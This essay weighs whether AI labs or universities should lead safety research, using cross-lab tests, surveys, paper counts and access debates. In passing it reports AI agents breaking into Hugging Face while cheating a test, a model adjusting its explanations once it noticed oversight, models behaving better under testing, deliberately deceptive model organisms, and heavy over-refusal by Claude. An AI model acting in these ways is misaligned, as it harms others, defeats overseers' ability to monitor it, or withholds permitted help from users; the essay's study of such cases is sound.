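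A 2025 trial suggests that AI companies can be good at finding faults, at least in other companies' models. OpenAI and Anthropic tested some of each other's systems, as The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests* reported. Anthropic found that two of OpenAI's general-purpose models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, offered little resistance to simulated requests to plan terrorist attacks or design biological weapons. OpenAI found that Claude models refused up to 70% of the questions in a test of whether they made things up, and that these refusals made them much less useful.

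Anthropic also reported that OpenAI's o3 was better aligned than its own models, a result it had no commercial reason to want. Both companies stressed that the tests were artificial, and Anthropic said its set-up might have put OpenAI's models at a disadvantage. Each company may already have known about the faults in its own models. Still, both companies produced useful criticism when they tested each other's models, which makes the case for adding a second team stronger than the case for keeping builders out of safety research.

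### Faster products and a better reputation

A more radical objection is that safety researchers do harm by working at labs at all. Remmelt Ellen, in *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research*, gives several reasons. Methods for inspecting and aligning models also help engineers turn them into products. A respected safety team makes a lab look responsible, which helps it recruit idealistic researchers, lobby politicians and attract customers. Managers can also move safety staff to product work when competition gets tougher. If speeding up development in these ways adds more danger than the research removes, people who care about safety should not work at labs.

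The 2017 work on human preferences, which later went into ChatGPT, is a good example of the first reason. But one example does not show that the harm usually outweighs the benefit. To know that, someone would have to estimate how labs would have behaved without their safety teams, and Ellen does not try to.

80,000 Hours, which gives career advice and lists jobs at labs, disagreed with him. Its representative wrote that working at a lab can be the best career step for some of its readers, even in roles outside safety. A commenter argued that if a worried researcher turns down a job, somebody less skilled and less worried will take it, so the lab will still get the good publicity but its staff will on average care less about safety. The commenter thought that an ordinary engineer who raised concerns might be taken more seriously than a member of the safety team, because raising concerns is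 the safety team's job.

Ellen replied that he was thinking about a whole community's decision rather than one person's, as they were. If 80,000 Hours and similar organisations stopped recommending these jobs, he argued, many people would notice and might start to resist what the labs were doing. The two sides disagreed partly about whether enough people would refuse together and partly about how easily labs could replace them, but neither offered figures.

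They also disagreed about whether insiders would warn the public. The commenter expected them to speak up once the danger was close, while Ellen asked why nobody had done so already. In the autumn of 2026 OpenAI fired three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive company information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputed Balesni's account. Whoever is right, Balesni says former colleagues are now afraid to speak, and worried insiders are less useful to everyone else if they keep quiet.

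### What experts asked of labs in 2023

Experts surveyed in April and May 2023 agreed on quite a lot of what labs should do. Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, describe how the Centre for the Governance of AI invited 92 people to rate 50 statements about labs, and 51 replied. Of these, 25 were from labs, 13 from academia and 13 from think tanks and nonprofits. People could name more than one sector, and nobody named government. Of the 33 who agreed to be named, 11 worked at Google DeepMind.

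Respondents rated each statement from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). The table gives the share who agreed at least somewhat, followed by each group's average rating.

| Labs should | Agreed | Lab staff | Academics | Civil society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| commission outside audits before deploying powerful models | 98.0% | 1.80 | 1.82 | 1.82 |
| have a significant fraction of staff work on safety rather than capabilities | 96.1% | 1.68 | 1.82 | 1.64 |
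| pause development if they detect sufficiently dangerous capabilities | 92.2% | 1.36 | 1.91 | 1.91 |
| give independent researchers access to deployed models | 84.3% | 1.38 | 1.00 | 0.82 |
| notify an appropriate government body before deploying powerful models | 72.5% | 0.55 | 1.45 | 1.00 |
| let other labs' researchers examine powerful models before deployment | 59.0% | 1.22 | 0.33 | 0.17 |

Lab staff seem to have preferred scrutiny by other labs to notifying a government, while academics seem to have preferred the reverse. But the groups were small, and Schuett and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between them on any statement. They also suspected that the statements' abstract wording had raised agreement, and thought their list of experts probably leaned towards people they already knew.

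The wording also limits what the survey can show. All 50 statements were about what labs should do, so respondents could not say that somebody else should do it instead. The most popular form of outside scrutiny was an audit commissioned by the lab, which would normally choose and pay the auditor. The statement on independent researchers proposed giving them access through an API, which lets a program send a model questions and receive its answers, but did not mention access to the model's weights. The survey is therefore good evidence that experts in 2023 wanted labs to do safety research and accept outside checks, but it provides little evidence on who they thought should have the final say.

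### Paying for the work without judging it

Leading can mean four things, and the arguments for the builders most strongly support two of them, paying for the research and doing it. Labs create the risk, so they should bear much of the cost. They also control the models, so their staff have to do at least the research that requires changing them.

The case for letting labs choose the research questions is weaker. Their staff know where a new model behaves strangely, so it would be a mistake to ignore them. But a lab can protect itself by not asking awkward questions, which is harder to detect than a false answer. Some of the money should therefore go to questions that other people choose, as in the UK's Alignment Project. Paying outsiders can still improve a lab's reputation, so this does not fully answer Ellen.

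None of the arguments for having builders lead safety work justifies letting them judge the results. Causing a risk doesn't qualify them to decide how much of it other people should accept. Builders may understand the evidence best, which is a reason for an outside judge to question them closely. Judging also includes deciding what the public gets to read. As recently as 5 October 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what outside evaluators could publish, according to sources in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. OpenAI said it did not want approval rights over the full text of reports. Anthropic said it left publication to evaluators it had worked with before but reserved the right to approve reports by new ones.

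The drug industry has long separated testing a product from approving it. The company that develops a drug knows it best, and tests it in the laboratory and on animals, then in increasing numbers of people. It pays for the trials, often hires hospitals or specialist firms to run them, and usually proposes what they will measure. It then gives the results to a regulator, such as the US Food and Drug Administration, which can ask for more evidence and decides whether the company may sell the drug.

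Critics quoted by CNBC compare AI companies' self-policing to letting drug makers sell products without clearance. *Certified Safe* (2024) sets out a case for requiring similar approval for frontier models. It argues that labs develop these models in similar stages, which would give a regulator natural points to check them. Labs also volunteer little information about safety, so a regulator might need the power to refuse approval in order to get it.

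The comparison with drug trials fails in several ways. A drug trial tests a fixed substance and measures an outcome such as survival, and doctors have a fair idea of which patients the result applies to. Evaluators have much less idea of how a model will behave outside their tests. A model may also detect that it is being tested, as Apollo Research found with Claude, and could behave better as a result, which a drug cannot do.

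Drug approval is also slower than AI development. Amodei says in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that a drug typically takes seven to eight years to get through the regulatory process. Labs often replace a model within months and alter it in the meantime. Brundage and colleagues warn that some findings of an AI audit may become misleading within days or weeks.

An AI model can cause harm before anyone outside the company has used it, whereas a new drug poses little danger to the public while it stays in the maker's laboratory. Tom's Guide reported that the OpenAI agents that broke into the AI company Hugging Face in 2026 were internal systems trying to cheat on a test. Approval just before sale would have come too late to prevent the break-in. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to examine how a company uses its models internally, how it protects them and how it makes decisions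 about safety.

These are good reasons to doubt that an approved model would be as well understood as an approved drug. But they aren't reasons to leave the judgement to the lab that built it, because if the tests are unreliable, the lab's reading of them is unreliable too.

Amodei himself wants the government to have the final decision, with the power to block models that fail safety tests. In the same essay he proposes compulsory outside testing of large models for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. He prefers the example of aviation regulators, but thinks comparisons with aircraft or drugs may no longer fit if AI becomes more like nuclear material.

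But Calvin says the draft bill Anthropic shared with Congress would make it extremely hard for the government to block a model and would override significant parts of state law. The six companies that signed an accord at the White House in September 2026 promised to work with an outside auditor or evaluator, but NPR describes these steps as voluntary, and a company can still release a model if an auditor objects.

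## How much safety research comes from companies and how much from universities?

Universities publish more papers on AI safety than companies do, but other researchers cite the companies' papers far more often. Nobody has counted the whole field. Existing counts put the companies' share of the research anywhere from about a twentieth to more than a third, depending on whose papers they include, what they call safety and how they treat papers whose authors work in several places.

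### Five companies and six universities

The most direct comparison comes from Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*. They collected 9,439 papers from January 2020 to March 2025 on generative AI (systems that produce text, images and the like). Each paper had an author at one of five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) or six American universities (Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford, UC Berkeley and the University of Washington). They searched the titles and abstracts for words such as "alignment", "bias" and "risk", then had a language model check the matches, which left 1,178 papers on safety and reliability.

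The universities had 795 of these papers and the companies 383, about two to one. But this count credits a university with a whole paper even if nine of the ten authors work somewhere else, so Strauss and colleagues also divided each paper among its authors. If two of a paper's four authors worked at OpenAI, OpenAI got credit for half the paper and half its citations. Counted this way, the universities had 438 safety papers and the companies 255, which raises the companies' share from 33% to 37%.

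| | Six universities | Five companies |
|---|---|---|
| Safety papers, counted whole | 795 | 383 |
| Safety papers, divided among authors | 438 | 255 |
| All generative-AI papers, divided among authors | 3,578 | 1,527 |
| Citations of all these papers | 78,858 | 119,845 |
| Average citations per paper | 22 | 78 |

Neither figure measures the companies' share of the world's safety research, because the sample includes most of the leading Western labs but only six universities. It also leaves out nonprofits and government institutes unless their staff co-wrote a paper with someone at one of the eleven organizations. Adding Oxford, Tsinghua and a few hundred other universities would make the companies' share much smaller.

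For safety research alone, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations than any of the six universities. Strauss and colleagues also checked whether this was because the companies worked on popular topics. After they adjusted for topic, a company's paper still had about 4.5 times the odds of being among the most cited 1%.

A few famous papers account for many of these citations, and one of them is somehow missing from the data. OpenAI's paper on training language models to follow instructions had about 13,000 citations. Including it would have raised OpenAI's total for all its generative-AI research, 17,709, by almost three-quarters. The companies' true lead was therefore probably larger than the table suggests, but citation totals are a rough measure when one paper can change them this much.

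Citations also measure attention better than merit. Researchers who build on a company's model will usually cite the paper that describes it, whether or not they think it is good. Strauss and colleagues point out that universities often establish the basic ideas that companies refine. Companies' researchers may also read each other's work more than they read everyone else's. According to *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025), which covers AI research in general, industry-funded papers cite other industry-funded work more often than work with other funding. But the difference is only 2%, far too small to explain a lead like this one.

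The ranking also changes with the method. *Still a drop in the bucket*, from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), lists Google, Carnegie Mellon and Stanford as the biggest producers of AI safety articles. When ETO counted only highly cited articles, Carnegie Mellon came first. So the companies' lead in total citations doesn't mean that they write most of the influential papers. A company with one or two very widely cited papers can have more total citations than a university with many well-cited ones.

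### Who writes the conference papers

The labs' share of safety research looks much smaller in a wider sample. Machine-learning researchers publish much of their peer-reviewed work at conferences rather than in journals, and three of the most important conferences are ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, a 2026 post, used a language model to classify every paper these conferences had accepted since 2019, based on its title and abstract. The model classed 2,328 of the 55,794 papers, or 4.2%, as AI safety. The share rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026, although the 2026 figure does not yet include NeurIPS.

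The team then searched the papers' full text for links to safety organisations, including the labs. Suppose a university student leads a paper with ten authors, one of them a mentor at Google DeepMind. Google DeepMind gets no credit if only the leading organisation counts, credit for a whole paper if any affiliation counts, and credit for a tenth of a paper under the method of Strauss and colleagues.

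Google DeepMind led 42 of the safety papers (1.8% of the total), and its staff appeared on 107 (4.6%). People outside the company led 65 of those 107, often with Google DeepMind's researchers as mentors or junior partners.

The first method somewhat favours other organisations over labs. MATS, the mentoring programme, came top with 48 papers, partly because the team credited a fellowship programme as a paper's host even if it appeared only in the acknowledgments. Mila, a research institute in Quebec, came second with 46, but the team admits that it was more generous to Mila than to the companies and credited it with some papers that its members had only helped to write.

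OpenAI's staff appeared on 74 papers and Anthropic's on 51. With Google DeepMind's papers, the total for the three labs is at most 232, or 10% of all the papers, since some may have authors from more than one lab. The three labs led at most about 5%, since neither OpenAI nor Anthropic led more papers than Google DeepMind. These figures are compatible with the share of a third or more that Strauss and colleagues found for five companies, because the conferences take papers from universities all over the world.

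Most of the newcomers to the field don't seem to belong to its established organisations. Of the 954 safety papers from 2026 whose full text the team could retrieve, only 150 (16%) had a visible link to any safety organisation, training programme or funder on its list, which includes labs, safety nonprofits and the main philanthropic funders. In 2019 five of nine papers had such a link, though nine papers are too few to support a firm comparison. The team estimates that it missed about 10% of affiliations, and correcting for that would still leave the 2026 figure below 20%.

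The other 804 papers probably came mostly from ordinary machine-learning researchers at universities, with some from companies the team did not track. The established organisations are publishing more papers every year, but the rest of the field is growing faster. This fits Naomi Saphra's remark that academia has no shortage of interested students. If the trend continues, the labs' share of peer-reviewed safety papers will shrink.

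But some of these people may not have changed their work much. A researcher who used to study how to fool image classifiers can apply similar methods to chatbots, and a language model might now class the result as AI safety. The team did not score how relevant each paper was to serious risks, and it acknowledges that it may have included narrow papers only vaguely connected to those risks. The results therefore suggest that many more people are publishing on subjects related to safety, but not necessarily that the number of dedicated safety researchers has grown a hundredfold.

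### What counts as a safety paper

*Whose Safety?* (2026), by Silva and Serena Oduro, found similar growth at a larger group of conferences. It covered 69,290 papers from 2020 to 2025, drawn from the same three conferences plus one on AI in general, three on language processing and three on AI ethics. Safety papers rose from 34 in 2020, or 0.5% of that year's papers, to 1,282 in 2025, or 6.4%. The three-conference count for 2025 was lower, at 744, because it covered fewer conferences, but the share was almost the same, at 6.1%.

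This agreement is less reassuring because both teams could easily have made the same mistakes. They both used DeepSeek language models and sorted papers into very similar classes. Silva and Oduro did check their results against a model from another family, and one of them judged 131 labels on which the two models disagreed. She sided with the study's label in 96 cases (73%). This is decent for the hardest cases, but it also shows how often either label could plausibly fit a paper.

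They deliberately defined safety narrowly, as work on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems, which usually puts research on social bias under ethics. They wanted to test what labs' safety policies and research agendas leave out, and they argue that the omissions include harm to Black people. Only 8 of their 2,182 safety papers mentioned race. They acknowledge that their definition makes a low number likely, but they also found that papers about racial harm almost never described it as a safety problem.

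Silva and Oduro counted 1,213 ethics papers in 2025, so treating discrimination by AI systems as a safety problem could nearly double the size of the field. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, defined safety more broadly, including robustness and explanations of simpler models. They found 2,874 papers purely about safety and another 609 that mixed safety with ethics, at twelve conferences over the same six years. This is well above Silva and Oduro's total, even though they did not yet have the 2025 papers from NeurIPS and ICML.

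The definition of safety research also affects the split between companies and universities. Academics write most of the research on ethics and bias, so including it makes safety research look more academic. Strauss and colleagues included it, and they would probably have found a company share higher than 37% if they had used Silva and Oduro's definition.

### Which topics each side studies

Companies concentrate on alignment and on testing their models. Strauss and colleagues sorted the safety papers into eight topics and found that these two accounted for most of the companies' influence and were growing quickly. They also found that companies had largely stopped publishing on ethics and bias, leaving those topics to universities.

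Neither universities nor companies publish much about what happens when people use AI in ordinary life. Strauss and colleagues searched all the generative-AI papers for words connected with areas such as medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion. Only 6% of the universities' papers and 4% of the companies' matched. Universities wrote about 2.3 generative-AI papers for every one from a company, but the gap was wider on medicine (53 papers to 9) and misinformation (53 to 8). The counts were close on false or invented answers (28 to 24). Companies may study this fault because it annoys paying customers.

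These keyword searches of titles and abstracts will have missed some papers, and most of the papers they found were not mainly about safety. But Silva and Oduro found something similar using a different method. Under 1% of the safety papers they examined used evidence from deployed systems, and about 1% involved studies of people. Universities produce most of the little research there is on AI in use. One reason they don't do more is that companies hold most of the data.

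IAPS looked more closely at what the labs studied, reviewing 80 papers published by Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI between January 2022 and July 2024. That count comes from the corrected edition of September 2024. The first edition covered only 61 papers because a fault in IAPS's code had left some out. IAPS counted a paper if it appeared on a lab's website or its first author worked at the lab, and gave each paper a single topic. It then considered what the companies stood to gain from each topic, looking at their reputation, present or future regulation, and whether the research would make their products more useful.

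| Topic | Papers | What companies stand to gain or lose, according to IAPS |
|---|---|---|
| Better use of human feedback in training | 31 | More helpful chatbots that offend fewer people |
| Interpretability | 19 | Appeals to technical recruits; might help with regulation or bring it on sooner |
| Robustness to unusual or hostile inputs | 10 | Opens up high-stakes uses such as surgery and driving |
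| Safety evaluations | 9 | Lets companies claim that models are safe and shape the tests they must pass |
| Tendencies to seek power | 3 | Little benefit yet; limits might make AI agents less useful |
| Honesty | 3 | More dependable products |
| Safety by design | 2 | Speculative and slow to pay off |
| Unlearning dangerous knowledge | 2 | May help companies comply with privacy law |
| Model organisms of misalignment | 1 | Could cause alarm, regulation and legal liability |
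| Safety of many interacting AI systems | 0 | Useful, but hard to say whose system is at fault |
| Controlling untrusted AI systems | 0 | Little publicity value, but no strong reason to avoid it |

Companies mostly published on topics that would help them sell AI. The best example is human feedback, which labs used to make products such as ChatGPT and which was the topic of 39% of the papers. IAPS expected companies to favour versions of human feedback that already worked over more speculative ones, such as having a human judge a debate between two AI systems.

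A model organism is a small AI system that researchers deliberately give a dangerous trait to study it, much as biologists study a disease in mice. In one Anthropic experiment, researchers trained models to be deceptive and found that standard safety training generally didn't stop the deception. The public may hear only that a company has built a deceptive AI. IAPS also noted that a company that has shown how its products might be unsafe could have more trouble in court if one later causes harm.

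Incentives explain only part of the table. Honest models would be very valuable to companies, yet IAPS found only three papers on honesty. Companies may have found the problem too hard, or they may have kept commercially useful results to themselves. Interpretability brings little immediate profit, but it had 19 papers, most of them from Anthropic. IAPS suggested that this might reflect Anthropic's values and history more than any general incentive. Chris Olah, one of Anthropic's founders, has led that work from the start and seems to have influenced what the company studies.

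IAPS predicted that research on model organisms, safety by design and the safety of interacting systems would progress slowly unless governments, philanthropists or academics supported it. It expected companies to do somewhat more on control, honesty, power-seeking and unlearning. Control means keeping an AI system from doing harm even if it has aims its developers don't want. For example, a weaker, trusted model can check code written by a stronger one for hidden security holes.

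Academics did not fill most of these gaps at the main conferences. The three-conference count, which runs to 2026, includes 2,328 papers, of which 45 were on interacting AI systems, 9 on control and 5 on model organisms, compared with 657 on interpretability and 457 on alignment training. Silva and Oduro found the same pattern, with interpretability, alignment training and deliberate attacks on models making up 72% of the safety papers they counted. Academics and companies therefore seem to concentrate on some of the same subjects. Academics have careers to think about too, and a paper usually needs a clear result that reviewers can check.

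The conference figures may exaggerate how neglected these topics are, because labs also publish research outside conferences. Anthropic, for instance, has put work on model organisms on its own alignment website. IAPS also left out several DeepMind studies of cooperation between AI systems because their titles lacked the right keywords, their first authors worked elsewhere or DeepMind's website did not link to them. A zero in IAPS's table means that it found no papers that fitted its rules, but people at the labs may still have been working on the subject.

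### How much of a lab's research is about safety

Companies devote a slightly larger share of their published generative-AI research to safety than universities do. In data from Strauss and colleagues, about one paper in six from the five companies was on safety, compared with one in eight from the six universities. But companies publish only part of their work, and they have good commercial reasons not to reveal how they make their best models more capable. Safety papers are less likely to help a competitor, so safety probably makes up a larger share of what companies publish than of what their staff work on.

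Publishing habits make comparisons between labs even harder. In *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026), a blogger collected 59 posts from OpenAI, 86 from Anthropic and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's index. A language model judged from the titles alone whether each was about safety. The safety share appeared to be rising at OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, at Google DeepMind, but was clearly falling at Anthropic. The blogger concluded that Anthropic's reputation as the safety company came mostly from its work around 2023, and that people judging only by recent output might rank it level with OpenAI.

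That conclusion is too strong for the evidence. The count left out Anthropic's alignment website, where the company publishes much of its safety research. Anthropic had also begun to write more about its products, which would lower the safety share even if its researchers did as much safety work as before. The blogger mentions this possibility and also warns that a post on a company's front page is not equivalent to a paper in an index. Google DeepMind publishes a lot of science unrelated to chatbots, which makes its safety share look small next to those of the other two.

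A better measure would be the share of staff time or computing power that each lab devotes to safety, but outsiders can't work that out from publications. OpenAI used this measure when it promised 20% of its computing power to safety, a promise it broke.

### What paper counts miss

The conference counts leave out workshop papers, preprints, company reports and blog posts. The three-conference study warns that a great deal of safety research appears only in these forms, and describes its figures as a measure of how far safety has entered mainstream AI research. This omission probably makes the labs look less productive than they are. OpenAlex, the large research database from which Strauss and colleagues took most of their papers, had none from Anthropic, one of the most cited organisations in the field, so they had to collect those from Anthropic's website.

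Even Strauss and colleagues excluded system cards, the reports that labs publish about the abilities and risks of new models. Some of these reports contain evaluations that nobody else could have carried out at the time. Companies also leave some research unpublished. IAPS notes that they may do this because the research would help competitors or attackers, or because nobody has time to write it up. University researchers have more reason to publish, since their jobs often depend on it.

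Counting papers also treats a minor improvement to a test as equal to a new way of training models. Citation counts only partly correct for this, and citations come too late to help with recent work. The obvious alternative is to ask experts. For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (summer 2026), seven reviewers, most of them academics, graded nine AI companies on 37 indicators. Technical safety research is one of four indicators under "existential safety", along with a company's strategy, its internal monitoring and its support for outside research.

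Anthropic and OpenAI got a D+ in this category, Google DeepMind got a D and the other six companies failed. The grades are averages of personal judgements and cover much more than research, so they can't be used to judge whose papers are best. The institute also campaigns on AI risk, so it isn't a neutral examiner. But the reviewers included Stuart Russell and David Krueger, who know the technical work well, and some of the panel doubted that interpretability could make advanced AI safe, because "detection is not prevention". Interpretability is the largest topic in both big conference counts and the second largest in IAPS's review of the labs. If these reviewers are right, much of the growth in safety papers, at universities as well as companies, has been in work on finding dangers that researchers may not know how to remove.

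## What can each side do that the other cannot?

What labs and academic groups publish depends largely on their computing power, access to models and to data on how people use them, staff, time, and freedom to choose a question and publish the answer. Labs have far more computing power and access, and they can outbid universities for staff. Universities usually have more freedom and can spend longer on a question.

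### Computing power and staff

Private owners hold nearly 80% of the world's AI computing power, according to *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, an opinion article (Hatheway, 2026). *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Chesterman and Loy, 2026) reports that in 2021 the US government allocated $1.5 billion to academic AI research outside defence, while Google spent the same amount on DeepMind alone. By 2024 companies were producing 90% of notable AI models.

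For safety research the gap matters less than these figures suggest, because a researcher who tests a finished model doesn't have to train it. The gap matters most when the research is about training itself. To find out whether a new training method makes models more honest, a team has to train one model with the method and another without it, preferably several times and at several sizes. An academic group can do this with small models, but the result may not hold for large ones. Public supercomputers such as the UK's Isambard-AI help a little.

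Universities also lose most of the people they train. About 70% of new AI PhDs go straight into industry, according to research by Ahmed and colleagues cited in *Towards Industrial Convergence* (Houssard, 2025). For comparison, Houssard gives a share of 40% for a synthetic biology laboratory with unusually close ties to industry. Hatheway gives nearly the same figure for AI as Ahmed, quite possibly from the same count. Both AI figures cover the whole field rather than safety alone. Pay is one obvious reason people leave. Transformer reports that the average PhD stipend in computer science is roughly a fifth of the median salary of OpenAI's technical staff.

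The loss probably hurts safety research most a few years later, when new students need supervisors. Naomi Saphra and a co-author wrote in 2024 that demand for supervision had already pushed some academics who study language processing into interpretability.

### From the chat window to the training data

What researchers can learn about a model depends on how much access they have. For example, anyone with a chat window can test a model for sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users. They can ask the same medical question twice, once neutrally and once with a wrong opinion attached, and see whether the answer changes. With a programming interface, a researcher can do this thousands of times and measure how often the model gives in.

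Outsiders with this kind of access can't see where a behaviour comes from. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* that when a request fails, an outsider can't tell whether a filter blocked it, the model refused or the app cut the answer off. The company may also change or withdraw the model during a study, so nobody can repeat the experiment.

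Fine-tuning means training a finished model a little further on one's own examples. Some companies sell this as a service but keep the model's weights private. Researchers can use the service to test how easily a customer could undo a model's safety training, and Longpre and colleagues list several teams that undid the training without the company's checks detecting it. But without the weights, researchers can't see what changed inside the model.

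An interpretability researcher needs a model's weights to look for a pattern of internal activity that appears when the model flatters someone, suppress it, and check whether the flattery stops. But the researcher can't determine from the weights alone which training examples caused the pattern.

A researcher with a model's checkpoints and training data can test which examples taught it to flatter people. The researcher finds the first saved copy that flatters, looks at what the model had just learned from, and retrains it without those examples. Chesterman and Loy note that many companies that advertise open models release the weights but withhold the training data, so researchers often can't run this test even on an open-weight model. Access to the model also can't show whether real patients stopped taking their medicine because of what it told them. That takes records of how people use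 the model, which the company holds, or a study of the patients.

### Does frontier research need a lab?

An academic group can inspect and retrain an open-weight model roughly as capable as the best closed model of a few months earlier. Edwards and Emberson, of the research organisation Epoch AI, estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models trailed closed ones by about four months. A Mozilla report in September put the gap at just over four months, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*. David Krueger told Transformer that many researchers feel they have to work in industry to study the best models, but open-weight models are a good reason to doubt that they do.

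A job at a lab doesn't guarantee deep access either. Transformer reports that some employees say they have little more than academics do.

An open-weight model is sometimes the better tool even for people who can pay for a closed one. When Hugging Face investigated the break-in by OpenAI's agents, its staff first tried to analyse the attack with commercial frontier models, but the models' safety filters blocked the work. The staff then switched to an open-weight model on their own computers (disclose.io, *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research*, 2026).

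But the four months measure the models' capability, and an open-weight model with the same test scores as a closed one is still a different model with different training. OpenAI found that the written reasoning of its GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than the previous model's. When OpenAI tested whether Astra could evade oversight, the model began to recognise that it was being watched and adjusted its explanations. Nobody could have learned this by studying another company's model, and outsiders couldn't have tested Astra before its release without OpenAI's help.

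Outsiders who test a lab's public product also cannot see how the lab runs its models internally. In *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026), an article in Fortune, the researchers Alan Chan and Sam Manning warn that labs often run models internally without safeguards. A public product may have excellent filters while the company itself uses the same model without them.

The claim that frontier work needs a lab is right for research on unreleased models, training runs and how labs use their own models internally. It is much weaker for questions about how models of this general kind behave, which probably cover most of what academics want to study. Even where the claim holds, researchers need a lab's cooperation more than a job there. Anthropic, for example, has given outside evaluators much the same access as its employees.

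### Studying people, and taking longer over it

Universities are better equipped to study AI's effects on people. To test whether a flattering chatbot makes lonely users more dependent on it, for example, a team would have to expose some people to the flattery. At a university, an ethics board would first consider the risks and whether the participants had properly consented.

*Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17. Interviewees said the lack of formal ethics review in companies and nonprofits hinders studies with people, especially risky ones. One nonprofit manager deals with this by paying for student fellowships at universities. Two interviewees cited Facebook's 2014 study of whether emotions spread between users as an example of what can go wrong when a company experiments on its customers.

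Studies with human participants are slow and expensive. One interviewee said a purely computational paper costs under $1,000, while another lost a grant and had to abandon a $300,000 study of how people interact with AI. Survey respondents, rating obstacles from 0 to 4, put lack of time highest at 2.6, followed by funding at 2.3 and finding participants at 1.8. Universities have the ethics boards and expertise for this work but often lack the money.

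Companies can observe millions of users but have less of the independent oversight that would make their results credible. Bo and colleagues suggest that nonprofits could act as go-betweens, so that academics could study companies' usage data under a university's ethics rules. However, about 71% of their survey respondents were academics and only one interviewee worked in industry, so few of the people they heard from could speak for the companies.

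Universities also employ psychologists, doctors and lawyers, whose knowledge bears on questions such as what counts as harm, but safety researchers don't always use it. In the survey, technical researchers worked with other disciplines less often than any other group. Some students also had less academic freedom than might be expected. One said that their adviser cared only about improving test scores and achieving AGI, so they planned to include the questions they thought important in a thesis that looked like ordinary AI research.

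Academics who team up with companies may lose some freedom to choose their subjects. Houssard examined about 9,000 AI papers with published code and found that mixed teams of academics and company researchers chose questions and working practices closer to industry's, and that their papers and code did better. Their choices may have been closer to industry's partly because academics who already shared a company's interests were more likely to work with it.

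Universities are also supposed to offer peer review, which many safety researchers criticize. Even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, and Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, says that three months at the frontier is like three years anywhere else. Reviewing is hard, unpaid work, and some academics now hand it to ChatGPT. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center says that people who expect AGI within two years may feel they can't spend time writing.

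In 2023 Krueger listed the reasons safety researchers outside academia gave him for not publishing in the usual places: they were too busy, they didn't know how to write machine-learning papers, and they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to.

One good argument for peer review is that people who already work together tend to share assumptions, which a stranger is more likely to question. Transformer describes complaints from language-processing researchers that newcomers to interpretability keep reinventing existing methods because they don't engage with academic venues. It also quotes a paper that compares research on scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues its own aims, with the ape-language research of 50 years ago. The paper warns that researchers worried about rogue AI may read too much into ambiguous behaviour. Peer review is slow, but this matters less than it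 used to because most researchers in the field post their papers online before review and can correct them afterwards.

Chesterman and Loy think universities should stop trying to compete with companies at the frontier and instead judge the quality of research, keep reliable records of where data and results came from, and act as a counterweight to private interests. Both hold senior posts at the National University of Singapore, so they have some reason to look for a continuing role for universities. Their plan needs the companies' help, because academics can't check a lab's result without enough access to repeat the experiment.

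### Permission to test

AI companies can cut off outside researchers' access even to a chatbot. Longpre and colleagues, many of whom test AI systems themselves, report that companies suspended researchers' accounts without warning or a chance to appeal. They say some people chose milder tests to avoid trouble. Several companies run access programmes for researchers they select, but there was a strong impression that knowing someone at OpenAI helped an applicant get in.

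They propose a legal and technical safe harbour for good-faith testing. The company would agree not to sue researchers who follow its policy for reporting flaws, and not to suspend their accounts. The second promise is harder to keep, because a researcher and a criminal may type the same request. Longpre and colleagues therefore suggest that trusted universities or nonprofits vouch for researchers, or that companies at least offer a proper appeal.

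Computer security researchers won something similar in 2022, when the US Department of Justice told prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research. The policy creates no right enforceable in court. Ilona Cohen of HackerOne, a company that connects businesses with people who find flaws in their systems, told CyberScoop that the policy doesn't necessarily cover all AI research (*HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support 'good faith' AI research*).

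AI researchers also asked for an exemption from the part of US copyright law that forbids breaking digital locks. The Copyright Office refused in October 2024, as reported in IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024). The head of the office, Shira Perlmutter, reasoned that the researchers' trouble came from companies' control of their platforms rather than from the ban on breaking locks, according to Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout*. The office did clarify that common ways of testing AI don't break that law, which the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law counted as a partial win, but companies can still ban whomever they like. The office reviews these exemptions every three years, and it published its next set of proposals on 28 October 2026.

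In January 2026 HackerOne introduced a voluntary safe harbour for AI research. Companies that adopt it promise not to take legal action against researchers. They also agree to waive some of their terms of service and to support researchers if someone else sues them over authorised work. The safe harbour covers only systems that the company owns or controls, according to Help Net Security's *HackerOne extends Safe Harbor protections to AI testing* (2026).

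CyberScoop found that OpenAI and Anthropic kept tighter control over outside testing. OpenAI selects its outside testers and decides what to commission from them. Anthropic's policy protects people who test solely to find vulnerabilities they can report, and the company asks them to coordinate the timing of publication. Someone who measures how often Claude flatters people might not qualify for that protection.

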